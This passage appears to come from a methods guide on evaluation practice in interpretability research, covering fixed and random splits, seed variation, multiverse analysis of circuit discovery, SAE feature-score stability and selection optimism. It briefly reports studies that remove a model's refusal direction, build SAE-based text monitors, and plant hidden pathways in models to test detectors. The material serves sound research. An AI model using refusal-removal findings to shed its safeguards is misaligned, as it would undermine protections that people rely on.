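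Rerunning one condition does not show whether the change affects both models equally, so the researcher also has to run the second model under the old pipeline. If it scores 91.5% there, the gap between the models is half a point under both pipelines. If it scores 88%, the ranking of the models depends on which token the researcher reads, and the report has to include both results.

It helps to compare results before and after each change separately. The score of Kirin's preference probe fell after two repairs, one to the split and one to the shortened conversations, so the drop can't show how much each contributed.

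Armstrong and colleagues also tested whether removing a direction stops a model from refusing harmful requests. In Phi-3-mini, directions transferred through their better map recovered only 4% to 13% of the effect of the model's own direction. However, the transferred directions came from activations scaled to unit length, while the model's own direction came from unscaled ones. To explain the failure, they did what amounts to a bridging run, rebuilding the model's own direction from scaled activations. With this rebuilt direction removed, the model still refused 81% of harmful requests, against 13% with the original direction removed. The scaling was therefore enough to cause the failure, even with no transfer between models.

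Changes to the rules for including data need the same treatment. After their main run, Armstrong and colleagues added a rule that excluded one target, Gemma-2-27B, from the removal experiment because removing its own direction made every response repetitive. They conclude that the exclusion changes nothing important, but they report the results both ways, so readers can see that it changes the size of the effect. Adding harmful and harmless requests to the map's training data raised recovery from 71% to 82% without Gemma-2-27B, but only from 72% to 75% with it.

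### Fixing the test prompts and redrawing the rest

A fixed split makes comparisons precise, but it contains only one draw of the training data, so a series of experiments that never redraws it can't show how much that draw matters. To measure this, Armstrong and colleagues ran their main experiments with five random seeds. Each seed redrew the prompts that define the direction, the prompts used to fit the map, and the random control directions. They evaluated every seed and method on the same prompts.

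For refusal, the averages for the five seeds ran from 53% to 55% with the map fitted on ordinary questions, and from 101% to 104% with the better map, so the choice of prompts does not explain the gap between the maps. Another experiment carried a direction that picks out correct answers to science questions. When example answers from ten questions per dataset were added to the map's training data, average recovery was 43%, but the seeds ranged from 14% to 65%, and a study with one seed could have reported either extreme. With 200 questions per dataset, the range narrowed to 84% to 95%.

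Redrawing with other seeds also exposed a mistake in the original run (seed 0), which took its smaller sets of added prompts from the top of the list instead of selecting them at random. For a probe that distinguishes positive from negative reviews, the first reviews in the list were all positive, so performance rose and fell unevenly as the researchers added more. The other seeds did not show this pattern. If the researchers had kept the original selection as part of a fixed pipeline, every later experiment would have repeated the error, and they might have taken the uneven curve for a finding.

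The spread across seeds captures only part of the uncertainty, for two reasons. First, the evaluation prompts never change, so the spread leaves out the sampling error from choosing them. The refusal test used 64 harmless requests, and a single refusal rate near 50% on 64 requests has a standard error of about six percentage points, however closely the seeds agree. Second, the redrawn data came from the same pools. Each seed divided the same 384 harmful requests between defining the direction and fitting the map, so the seeds overlap heavily and give little evidence about requests from elsewhere.

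The 110 pairs of models overlap too, because each of the 11 models appears in many of them. Resampling pairs as if they were independent gave an interval of 47% to 59% around the 54% average. Resampling whole models gave 37% to 70%, and Armstrong and colleagues use the wider intervals throughout.

In the running example, the researcher can keep the 400 test statements fixed and divide the other 1,600 into training and validation parts five times, keeping templates whole and labels balanced as before. The stored file then needs five columns, one for each division. Every method has to use the same five divisions so the researcher can compare methods within a division as well as on each test statement. This takes 600 fits per experiment instead of 120. Any two training parts will share about 900 of their 1,200 statements, so five differences in the same direction are weaker evidence than they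 would be if they came from five independent experiments.

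## Finding out how much a result depends on the fixed choices

Redrawing the training and validation parts five times tests only one of the pipeline's many fixed choices. In the running example, the researcher reads activations at the full stop, fits a logistic regression and measures accuracy. Other researchers could reasonably choose differently at each step. If raw activations beat SAE features only when the probe reads the full stop, every experiment that reads the full stop will find the same advantage, and the repeated result will look like confirmation that raw activations are better in general.

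The most direct check is to run the other defensible versions of the analysis and count how often the conclusion changes. Psychologists developed this method, called multiverse analysis, and Mahale applied it to circuit discovery.

### One circuit analysis in 15,840 versions

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file a description of the system's general logic. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file the same description. The study used GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once.

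Mahale varied the seven choices listed in the first section, taking every option from published work. Two of the seven methods for disabling an edge don't use altered prompts, and the other five can each use four kinds, giving 2 + 5 × 4 = 22 combinations. With seven search objectives, two prompt wordings and five seeds, this made 7 × 22 × 2 × 5 = 1,540 searches. Combining each search with four metrics and three size thresholds gave 18,480 specifications. One search objective crashed every time, inside the software library's own code, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold, so 7,561 produced a result.

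A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement with two parts: whether the circuit lies mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it involves few or many components. If $n_c$ of the $N$ specifications lead to statement $c$, the share of pairs that disagree is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

For example, if six of ten specifications lead to one statement and four to another, then $6 \times 5 + 4 \times 3 = 42$ of the 90 ordered pairs agree and 48 disagree, so $F$ is 53%. Mahale measured an $F$ of 73.2%, against a pre-registered threshold of 20%. If the nine statements that occurred had been equally common, $F$ would have been about 89%. Disagreement about size explains only part of this, because 57.3% of pairs still disagreed when the statement named only the layers. In that case, 47.9% of specifications pointed to the early layers and 43.6% to the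 late ones.

The circuits themselves had little in common, with only 4% of the edges found in either circuit appearing in both in the median pair. This would matter less if the circuits still behaved the same way, so Mahale compared which prompts each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, barely more than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

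The next table gives the disagreement that remains if all analysts make the same choice in one respect and differ freely in the others.

| Choice made the same for everyone | Options | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Method of disabling an edge | 7 | 70.1% |
| Search objective | 7 (6 ran) | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Altered prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 2 | 72.3% |
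| Seed | 5 | 73.1% |

Using the same metric reduces disagreement the most, but well over half of the pairs still disagree. Using the same seed reduces disagreement by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The seed in this study only determines the sample of prompts, so the result doesn't apply to retraining models or SAEs with a new seed.

Which choices matter most also depends on what the analyst reports. The metric mattered most for the statement but explained only 0.7% of the variation in circuit size. The particular combination of disabling method and altered prompts explained 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, and the disabling method alone explained 4.4%.

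All of these figures depend on circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, 27.5% of pairs disagreed overall. The figure was 45% at 10 edges and ranged from 34% to 58% between 20 and 2,000 edges, while at 5,000 and 10,000 edges every circuit led to the same statement. Mahale also drew random circuits of the same sizes, and 42.3% of the random pairs of equal size disagreed. The discovered circuits were therefore more consistent overall and do carry some information. Their advantage comes from the smaller sizes, as they were more consistent at every size up to 200 edges. The random circuits were more consistent from 500 to 2,000 edges, but this is trivial, because a random set of 1,000 edges touches all 156 components of the model and so always produces the same statement.

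The study has one author and covers one model and one task. Mahale had pre-registered a replication on a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not yet run it. The threshold rule discarded 52% of the specifications overall, but 0.3% of those with one metric and 77.9% of those with another. As a result, the first metric accounts for a quarter of all specifications but half of the surviving ones.

The mapping from circuits to statements is also open to dispute. Other size cut-offs gave 70% to 77% disagreement, and the coarsest mapping, with only two possible statements, gave 39.5%. The headline number depends on the mapping, though every mapping tried gave a result far above the 20% threshold.

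The percentage also gives every specification equal weight. Analysts often copy popular settings, so two analysts may agree more often than two specifications drawn at random. The software lacks some defensible methods, but adding one that usually led to the most common statement would lower the percentage, so Mahale is wrong to call it a lower bound on those grounds.

### When the score is stable and the explanation is not

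Varying the pipeline can change something important even when accuracy stays the same, as Bensmail (2026) shows in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*. The study is about cancer genetics, but it uses regularised logistic regression, the same kind of model as the probe in the running example, with genes as inputs instead of activations. Bensmail trained 10,000 models to tell tumours from normal tissue, using 100 regularisation strengths on each of 100 splits.

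Strongly and weakly regularised models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, yet they relied on different genes. The gene HMGCS2 was among the 50 most important in 73 of the 100 splits for strongly regularised models, but in none for weakly regularised ones.

Researchers in genetics often average each gene's importance over a grid of regularisation strengths and report the top 50. Bensmail simulated 350 researchers who did this with grids centred on different strengths. The reported list shared 41 of its 50 genes with a single fitted model, and the centre of the grid largely determined which model that was (rank correlation 0.92). Eleven genes appeared only in the most strongly regularised models. A conventional grid recovered about three of them, and a grid centred on those models recovered about nine.

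Averaging can also produce a list that doesn't match any individual model. Bensmail rebuilt a published workflow and refitted it on 20 resamples of its patients. The closest refit contained 23 of the 50 reported genes, and none of the 50 appeared in all 20 refits.

The same problem could arise in experiment 3. Suppose the researcher lists the SAE features with the largest weights and calls them the model's "truth features". The five strengths in the grid run from 0.001 to 10, a factor of 10,000. In the cancer data, the important genes changed over a smaller range, a factor of 100 to 1,000. The list at strength 0.1 may therefore differ from the list at strength 10, even if both probes get 93% of the validation statements right. SAE features may behave differently from genes, but the researcher has already fitted all the probes and can check by comparing their largest weights.

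Descriptions of SAE features pose a similar difficulty. An SAE has too many features for people to label, so one language model writes a description of each feature from texts that activate it, and another scores how well the description predicts the feature's activity on other texts. Researchers use these scores to compare types of SAE. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested how much the scores depend on the scoring pipeline by changing the collection of texts, the random draw of example texts, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions. They tested four kinds of score on SAEs from two language models.

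They measured stability with the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score when the pipeline changes. A value near 1 means that a feature keeps its score. One of the four scores, called simulation, asks a language model to predict the feature's activation on each token. For Pythia-160M, its ICC was 0.86 when only the wording of the description changed and about zero when the researchers redrew the example texts. The redraw accounted for 59% of the variance in this score, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. For all four scores and both models, the pipeline choices together outweighed the type of SAE.

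This instability was not visible in the averages. Across four collections of texts, the average of another score, detection, stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, while its ICC was only 0.15. Some of the variation in individual features' scores is legitimate, because a feature that responds to computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. That reason does not apply to random draws from the same collection. Yet for three of the four scores, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as would be expected by chance.

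van der Ben and colleagues used one scoring model, one layer of each language model and at most 267 features per condition, so the exact shares are uncertain. A low ICC can also mean that the features barely differ in quality, since the formula compares the two variances. Either way, a researcher should not pick out the "best" ten features from one draw. van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the random draw first, because it is the cheapest choice to vary and often the least stable. They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the lists of top features overlap less than twice as much as chance.

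### Seeds and hardware

Papers often report that a result holds "across seeds", but a seed can control very different things. In Mahale's study, it determined which prompts were used. It can also determine a control condition, or the initial weights of an SAE or of the language model.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) includes a control with an unrepresentative result. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, and some of them help a model continue a repeated pattern. When Xu removed 11 such heads from the model Pythia 1B, its accuracy on a pattern-copying test fell from 4.05% to 0%. As a control, Xu removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from each of the same layers. With the seed used throughout the paper, accuracy rose to 36.05%, as if the random heads had been lowering it.

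Xu then repeated the control with eight other seeds. Accuracy averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. The original seed had given the highest value of the nine, and further tests found no consistent mechanism behind it. The original seed was typical in the other two models Xu checked.

Xu advises using at least five seeds when a control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one seed adequate when the effect is small and as expected. Using only one seed in the second case is risky, because a researcher who repeats only the surprising controls will miss misleading ones that look normal. In Pythia 1B, one seed could have given a value near 4%, and nobody would have investigated. The seed that gave 0.65% would have made random heads seem to matter almost as much as the chosen ones.

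SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds can also learn substantially different features, often with fewer than half in common. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite this finding, by Paulo and Belrose, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear across seeds, while rare ones vary. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting this stability alongside the usual measure of how well the SAE reconstructs activations. They also point out that few comparisons between types of SAE check whether the differences between types exceed those between seeds.

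Few researchers can afford to retrain a language model, but some developers release several copies trained with different seeds. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied nine seeds of each of four small Pythia models. Heads that attend to the previous token appeared at around training step 1,000 in all of them, but their position in the model varied more. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times and used a screening method to find the heads behind one task. The method picked four heads in the first layer in one run, and heads in the last three of the eight layers in the other five. A probe that works best at layer 14 may therefore work best at a different layer in another training run of the same model design.

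Results can change even if the seed does not. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in language models and tested methods for detecting when a change to the activations produces the expected answer through one of these pathways. When they reran one GPT-2 configuration with the same code on a different graphics card, several AUROCs moved by up to 0.21. Changing the seed moved the averages for one of their main detectors by only a few hundredths in most conditions and did not change any qualitative conclusion.

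The 0.21 doesn't show that hardware matters more than seeds, because it comes from a single configuration, while the seed figures are averages over several, which vary less. Liu and Chen trace the change to a matrix decomposition and an optimisation in their pipeline, which gave different results on the two cards. They therefore report only averages over many configurations. Hardware affects a regularised logistic regression much less, because the regression has a single best set of weights and any machine that finishes the fit will get close to it.

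### The dispute about standard and random splits

Researchers in language processing argued about fixed splits well before interpretability researchers began to reuse them. *We Need to Talk about Standard Splits* (Gorman and Bedrick, 2019) re-examined nine programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on, whose developers had each claimed the best result so far on the same standard split. Gorman and Bedrick reproduced the scores on that split, but some of the rankings did not hold reliably when they divided the data at random. They argued that researchers should evaluate on random splits instead.

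*We Need To Talk About Random Splits* argued that random splits are too easy, as an earlier section described. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) looked beyond the split. They measured how much scores change with the sampled data, the random starting point and the choice of settings, and recommended varying as many of these as possible at once. Even a team that cannot retune its settings for every run gets a better estimate by varying the other factors than by holding them fixed.

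These positions conflict less than their titles make it seem, because they address different uncertainties. Random splits show whether a ranking depends on which of the 2,000 statements are in the test set, and newly written statements show whether it depends on how the original author wrote. Neither replaces the fixed split, which allows the paired comparison described in the previous section.

Recent interpretability studies differ in what they hold fixed. Xu generated one batch of test sequences and used it throughout the main analysis. Armstrong and colleagues fixed the test prompts and redrew everything else. Liu and Chen also redrew the prompt split for each seed, but ran their main GPT-2 experiments with one seed. If a study reports only that a result holds "over three seeds", readers therefore can't tell whether the test data changed.

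### An affordable procedure

Few teams can run thousands of specifications, and most don't need to. They can use the fixed split for the main comparison, then vary the seed, the split and the two or three most influential choices.

Suppose the main comparison is between experiments 1 and 3. On the fixed split, raw activations score 91.0% and SAE features 89.0%, a gap of two points. To find the influential choices, the researcher changes one at a time and repeats both searches, which takes 240 fits per change. The researcher measures how much the gap changes on the validation statements, because a choice that raises both scores by three points doesn't affect the comparison. Each option must be one that a competent researcher would defend, because a bad one widens the spread of results without revealing anything about the finding.

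Suppose the two choices that stand out are the token (full stop or last word) and the type of probe (logistic regression or a linear support vector machine, which is also a linear classifier with a regularisation strength). The researcher runs all four combinations, because changing one choice at a time can miss effects that appear only when both change, as with the disabling method and the altered prompts in Mahale's grid. The researcher runs each combination on five new random splits of the 2,000 statements, keeping templates whole and labels balanced as before, and leaves any sealed sets closed. That makes 4 × 5 × 240 = 4,800 fits. If the researcher saves the activations at both tokens, the language model has to process the statements only once.

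The results might look like this, with a positive gap meaning that raw activations did better:

| Token | Probe | Average gap (points) | Range over five splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | Logistic regression | 1.9 | 0.75 to 3.0 |
| Full stop | Support vector machine | 1.4 | 0.25 to 2.5 |
| Last word | Logistic regression | 0.6 | −1.0 to 1.75 |
| Last word | Support vector machine | −0.8 | −2.0 to 0.5 |

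Raw activations do better on every split with both probes at the full stop, but at the last word, whether they do better depends on the probe and the split. The researcher can therefore still claim an advantage for raw activations, but only at the full stop. Moving to the last word lowers the average gap by 1.3 points and changing the probe lowers it by 0.5. Doing both lowers it by 2.7, more than the sum of the two, so testing each choice separately would have missed the reversal.

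The report should include all four rows, next to the main result and its paired interval. Raw activations perform better in 15 of the 20 versions, but this does not mean there is a 75% probability that they are better, because all 20 versions use the same 2,000 statements and the researcher chose which options to include. For similar reasons, Mahale calculated no p-values across specifications.

Seeds need a separate check because the logistic regression gives almost the same answer from any starting point, but the SAE does not. Training new SAEs for all 24 layers would take a lot of compute, so the researcher trains two more with new seeds, only at the layer that did best in experiment 3. Suppose the probes on the three SAEs score 89.0%, 88.5% and 89.25%, but only 9 of the 20 most heavily weighted features in the original SAE have a close match in both of the others. The researcher can report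 the accuracy of SAE features at this layer with some confidence, because it hardly depends on the seed. But if the researcher presented the 20 features as the model's way of representing truth, the list would mostly describe one training run of the SAE.

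## Choosing layers and settings without inflating the reported score

In experiment 1, the researcher used 400 validation statements to choose among 120 configurations and a different 400 test statements to score the chosen one. If they had instead plotted test accuracy for every layer and reported the highest value, they would have used the same statements to choose the configuration and to score it. That score would have been too high even if no probe had trained on a test statement.

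### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose that all 120 configurations would get 80% of new statements right. With 400 statements, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.02, so a few configurations will reach 84% by luck, and the researcher will choose the luckiest. Write the score of configuration $i$ as

$$S_i = \mu + \sigma Z_i,$$

where $\mu = 0.80$, $\sigma = 0.02$, and $Z_i$ is the configuration's luck, a normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that one such number is below $x$. If the $m$ configurations have independent luck, the probability that all of them are below $x$ is $\Phi(x)^m$, and the average of the largest is

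$$a_m = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, \frac{d}{dx}\Phi(x)^m \, dx.$$

For $m = 120$ this is about 2.57. The winner therefore scores about 85.1% on average, five points more than it would get on new statements.

Real configurations do not have independent luck, because the researcher scores them all on the same 400 statements. If those statements happen to be easy, every score goes up. To allow for this, split each configuration's luck into a shared part $C$ and a part of its own, $E_i$:

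$$S_i = \mu + \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\, C + \sqrt{1-\rho}\, E_i\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two configurations. The shared part moves all the scores together, so it has no effect on which configuration wins, and it averages zero. Only the configuration's own part affects the choice, which gives

$$\text{selection optimism} = \sigma \sqrt{1-\rho}\; a_m.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, the factor $\sqrt{1-0.9} \approx 0.32$ cuts the five points to about 1.6. At this correlation, two probes with 80% accuracy differ on about 13 of the 400 statements, with one right and the other wrong. A correlation this high is plausible for neighbouring layers or similar regularisation strengths, but less so for layers far apart. The two probes from different models compared in an earlier section differed on 44 statements and had a correlation of 0.64. If that correlation held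 throughout a grid, the optimism would be about three points.

The next table gives the optimism in percentage points for grids of other sizes, still with a standard error of 0.02.

| Configurations tried | Independent errors | Error correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 24 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| 120 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 2.1 |

The optimism grows slowly with the number of configurations. Going from 120 to 1,000 raises it by about a quarter, whereas quadrupling the number of statements halves every figure in the table.

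These figures assume that all the configurations are equally good, which is the worst case because the luckiest one then always wins. When some configurations really are better, one of them often wins with ordinary luck. Suppose that 10 of the 120 have a true accuracy of 80% and the other 110 have 70%. The 110 are too far behind to win, so the researcher is in effect choosing among 10, and the optimism falls to 3.1 points if the errors are independent or 1.0 if they have a correlation of 0.9.

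In experiment 1, the winner scored 93.0% on the validation statements and 91.0% on the test statements. The two-point drop is an imprecise estimate of how much selection inflated the validation score, because the difference between two samples of 400 at this accuracy has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The real inflation could be close to zero or well above two points.

### Sizes measured in published studies

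Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured what choosing a layer on test data does to a probing result. They studied six neural networks built for EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. At each internal stage $s$ of a network, they fitted a logistic regression and recorded its score $M_s$. They then compared the best test score at any stage with the test score at the stage $\hat{s}$ that did best on validation data:

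$$\pi = \max_s M_s^{\text{test}} - M_{\hat{s}}^{\text{test}}.$$

Over 36 combinations of network, dataset and starting weights (pretrained or random), $\pi$ averaged 0.034, with a maximum of 0.191. It was largest for the dataset with the least test data. The average was 0.075 for an Alzheimer's disease dataset with 159 five-second test recordings, 0.016 for a dataset with 1,152 recordings, and 0.011 for one with 2,600. The Alzheimer's dataset has even less independent data than its 159 recordings suggest, because they come from only four people. The comparison across datasets is rough, because the dataset with 1,152 recordings uses accuracy and the other two use AUROC.

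$\pi$ can't be negative, and it combines two effects. Some of the test-chosen stage's score may be luck, which is selection optimism. The stage chosen on the validation data may also really be worse, perhaps because the validation and test data come from different people, and $\pi$ includes that loss.

The second effect probably explains much of the drop in test accuracy that Spanioli and David (2026) report in *GATEWATCH*. They built small monitors for language models that classify text using short logical rules over SAE features, such as "feature A or feature B, but not feature C". They evaluated these rules and several standard probes on 24 of the classification tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had collected. In an earlier version of their analysis, they used test accuracy to decide how many features each rule could draw on. When they used validation accuracy instead, average test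 accuracy fell by 0 to 1.4 points, depending on the method.

Ten of the 24 tasks have 3,975 test examples. At 80% accuracy, the standard error on that many examples is 0.6 points, so chance could raise a test score only slightly. But every task had only 100 validation examples, which gives a standard error of 4 points, so validation accuracy did not reliably identify the best setting. On the large tasks, the drop is therefore more likely to come from choosing worse settings than from inflated test scores. A researcher who sees a gap like this should consider enlarging the validation set.

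Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) report effects of a similar size in *Character Information in Language Models*. They asked whether a probe can read facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter, from a language model's activations. For each of 16 models and 11 tasks, they probed 12 layers with three-fold cross-validation on up to 800 examples, keeping each word in one fold. Choosing each fold's layer from the other two folds lowered each task's accuracy, averaged over the models, by 0.1 to 1.9 points.

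The formula predicts an optimism of 2.3 points for 12 equally good layers with independent errors and 80% accuracy on 800 examples. Every measured value was lower, as expected when layers share errors and some are clearly better than others.

### When the inflation changes a conclusion

Inflating a score by two points matters most in a comparison where researchers tried more layers or settings for one method than for the other. It hardly affects a claim that a probe scores 91% where guessing gives 50%.

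Researchers often compare a network's best layer with its output layer to find out whether the network loses information before the output. Selection doesn't inflate the output layer's score, because there is only one candidate. The best layer is picked from a dozen or more, so it can score higher than the output even if all the layers are equally good. In nine cases, Jeon and colleagues would have found an intermediate stage that beat the output if they had chosen the stage on test data. When they chose on validation data instead, the chosen stage scored more than 0.01 below the output. For LuMamba on the Alzheimer's data, the chosen stage went from 0.006 above the output to 0.139 below it.

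In 11 of the 36 cases, the intermediate stage kept a lead of more than 0.01. The largest lead, 0.202, was in the model that Jeon and colleagues built themselves. The same model with random weights had a lead of 0.183, so the lead must come mainly from the network's design rather than its training. The comparison with an untrained network revealed this, which choosing the layer properly could not have done. Jeon and colleagues recommend plotting that comparison next to every layer-by-layer result.

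The number of tries can also vary with the variable under study. In their preliminary runs, Acharya and colleagues probed every fourth layer and reported the maximum, so deeper models had more layers to choose from. They were studying how results change with model size, and larger models tend to be deeper, so selection optimism could have produced a false trend. They switched to 12 evenly spaced layers in every model. They had also decided in advance to restate the preliminary results if optimism averaged more than 0.03 and its correlation with depth exceeded 0.5. Neither happened, and they concluded that layer selection did not explain their scaling results.

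If two methods get grids of the same size, most of the inflation cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other, but some may remain. In experiment 3, predictions might differ more among the probes on SAE features than among the probes on raw activations. That would lower $\rho$ for the SAE features and inflate their score more, even with the same 120 tries.

Selecting on test data can also change the order of methods with close scores. Spanioli and David report that their methods kept the same order when they switched to selecting on validation data. That is true of their main comparison, where the full SAE probe led their best five-gate rules (those with at most five logical operations) by 0.90 points before the switch and 1.17 after it. However, three of their other variants reversed their order. These were within 1.1 points of one another under test selection and within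 0.3 points under validation selection, so neither order is good evidence of which variant is best.

### Keeping the choice away from the test data

The simplest remedy is a separate validation part, as in experiment 1. Selection then doesn't inflate the winning configuration's test score, even if it inflates the validation score. This takes almost no extra compute, but it leaves 400 fewer statements for training. To recover some of that loss, the researcher can refit the winning configuration on all 1,600 training and validation statements before opening the test part, then report the refitted probe's test score.

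The selection rule needs a tie-breaker, because with 400 statements several configurations may get exactly 372 right. The researcher could choose the strongest regularisation and then, if configurations are still tied, the earliest layer. Near-ties can also change the result substantially. For one model on the Alzheimer's data, Jeon and colleagues measured a gain from pretraining of 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in another, because validation scores were nearly equal and the two runs selected different stages. Neither choice used test data. When validation scores are this close, the researcher should report the test scores for every layer and mark the one selected on validation data.

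Cross-validation makes better use of the data than a single validation split. The researcher sets aside the 400 test statements and runs five-fold cross-validation on the other 1,600, keeping all statements from a template in the same fold. Each configuration's score is then based on 1,600 statements instead of 400, which roughly halves its standard error. The researcher picks the best configuration, refits it on all 1,600 statements and scores it once on the test set. The winning configuration's cross-validation score is still optimistic, so the researcher should not report it as the final result.

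When data are too scarce to reserve a test part, **nested cross-validation** lets every statement serve for fitting, choosing and testing, though never in the same round. For the 2,000 statements, it works as follows:

1. Divide the statements into five outer folds of 400.
2. Set one outer fold aside, and run the whole five-fold search described above on the other 1,600.
3. Refit the winning configuration on the 1,600 and score it on the fold set aside.
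4. Repeat with each of the other outer folds, and average the five scores.

The average of the five outer-fold scores describes the whole procedure of searching and fitting, not any single probe, because one outer fold may choose layer 14 and another layer 11. A researcher who needs a single probe runs the search again on all 2,000 statements, and the average estimates how well that probe will do. A standard error that treats the five scores as independent will tend to be too small, because any two outer folds train on mostly the same statements.

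| Method | Statements behind the choice | Statements behind the final score | Probe fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation split | 400 | 400 | 120, or 121 with a refit |
| Cross-validation with a separate test part | 1,600 | 400 | 601 |
| Nested cross-validation | 1,600 in each round | 2,000 | 3,005 |

Even 3,005 logistic regression fits on saved activations take little compute, so the main drawback of nested cross-validation is that it uses up the test part. A series that compares experiments on a fixed set of 400 test statements should use ordinary cross-validation inside the remaining data. Nested cross-validation suits a single study with a few hundred items, where a separate test part would be too small to give a reliable score.

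Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on 2 to 1,024 examples. No single method of choosing settings would have worked across that range, so they varied the method with the number of training examples. They chose from 10 settings for each type of probe and always used a separate test set of at least 100 examples.

| Training examples | How they chose the setting | Most fits needed |
|---|---|---|
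| Up to 3 | Best score on the training examples themselves | 10 |
| 4 to 12 | Cross-validation, leaving out every possible pair | 660 |
| 13 to 128 | Six-fold cross-validation | 60 |
| More than 128 | One split, 80% for fitting and 20% for validation | 10 |

With three examples or fewer, the choice is close to arbitrary, since a probe with thousands of weights can fit them perfectly under many settings. This may lead to a bad setting, but it does not inflate the reported score, which comes from the separate test set. The last step of the rule makes the choice less reliable just above 128 examples. With 128, cross-validation uses all of them to make the choice, but with 129, the choice depends on a validation part of about 26. At 80% accuracy, this raises the standard error from about 3.5 to 7.8 points. A researcher with a few hundred examples and probes that take little compute to train would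 do better to continue with cross-validation.

Validation data help only if they resemble the test data. In one experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues randomly flipped some training labels to imitate careless labelling, which also corrupted the validation labels. In another, they tested on altered text, such as prompts in a different language. In both experiments, they compared one logistic regression and one SAE probe fixed in advance, rather than using validation scores to pick the method.

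Adding candidates can also make the final result worse. In their main comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method for each task by its validation score, first from five standard methods and then from the same five plus SAE probes. With the larger set, they selected an SAE probe on 14 of 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. They acknowledge that including several SAE probes gives these probes several chances to score highest on validation data without being better. Reporting validation scores instead of clean test scores would have hidden the drop, because adding candidates cannot lower the best validation score.

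### Checking how much optimism a result contains

A researcher may have used the same data to choose a configuration and report its score, and have no new statements to test on. If they saved every configuration's answer to every statement, they can estimate how much the score is inflated without fitting anything. In this matched-half check, they divide the statements into two similar halves, choose the best configuration on one half, and compare its scores on both.

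For the 400 validation statements, the researcher splits the 80 templates into two groups of 40, with equal numbers of each template type, so that each half has 200 statements and the same balance of labels. Let $a$ be the configuration that scores best on half A and $b$ the one that scores best on half B. The estimate is

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[\big(S_A(a) - S_B(a)\big) + \big(S_B(b) - S_A(b)\big)\Big].$$

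Each difference compares a configuration's score on the statements used to choose it with its score on the other statements. Choosing on each half in turn matters because one half may be easier. If half A is easier by two points for all configurations, the first difference rises by two points, the second falls by two, and the average stays the same. The researcher repeats this over perhaps 50 random divisions and averages the results.

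Suppose the winners in experiment 1 average 93.6% on the half used to choose them and 92.1% on the other half. The optimism is then 1.5 points for a choice based on 200 statements. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of statements, the optimism for a choice based on all 400 is roughly $1.5/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.1$ points. Subtracting this from the winning validation score of 93.0% gives about 91.9%, which is close to the 91.0% measured on the test statements.

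This check measures only the optimism that comes from reusing the same items, because both halves come from one pool and the same configuration appears on both sides of each subtraction. A comparison of validation and test scores mixes that optimism with other differences between the sets. The check can't show whether new statements by another author would be harder. The scaling to 400 statements is approximate, because real differences between configurations make the optimism shrink at a different rate than the scaling assumes. The check also needs enough groups to divide. With the four test subjects in the Alzheimer's data, each half would have two people, and the estimate would depend mostly on which people were in each half.

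### Running the whole search where there is nothing to find

A null run can expose pipeline faults that inflate scores in ways no formula for selection optimism accounts for. The researcher removes any relationship between activations and labels, then reruns the entire pipeline. If the score is reliably above chance, the pipeline itself is inflating it.

The usual way to estimate the null result is to shuffle the labels. The researcher then has to repeat every step that used labels, including fitting all 120 probes and choosing the best. A common mistake is to refit only the layer 14 probe on shuffled labels because it scored best on the real ones. This gives the null result for a layer fixed in advance, which is the wrong comparison for a layer chosen by a search.

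Suppose a study uses cross-validation on 400 statements and reports that the best of 24 layers reaches 55% accuracy. The standard error for a single layer at 50% is 2.5 points, so 55% is two standard errors above chance, which would be significant for a layer chosen in advance. But if the layers had no information and their errors were independent, the best of the 24 would average 54.9%. The 55% is therefore not evidence of a signal unless the layers' errors are strongly correlated. Rerunning the analysis on shuffled labels would show how well the best layer scores by chance, without any assumption about the correlation.

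Shuffling labels should preserve the structure of the data. In the running example, every template has three statements of one kind and two of the other, so the researcher shuffles labels within each template. If all statements from a template had the same label, the researcher would instead exchange labels between whole templates, because shuffling the labels of individual statements would break the link between template and label and hide a leak from the probe recognising templates.

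Each shuffle costs a full search, or 120 fits here. If $B$ is the number of shuffles and $b$ the number that do at least as well as the real labels, the p-value is

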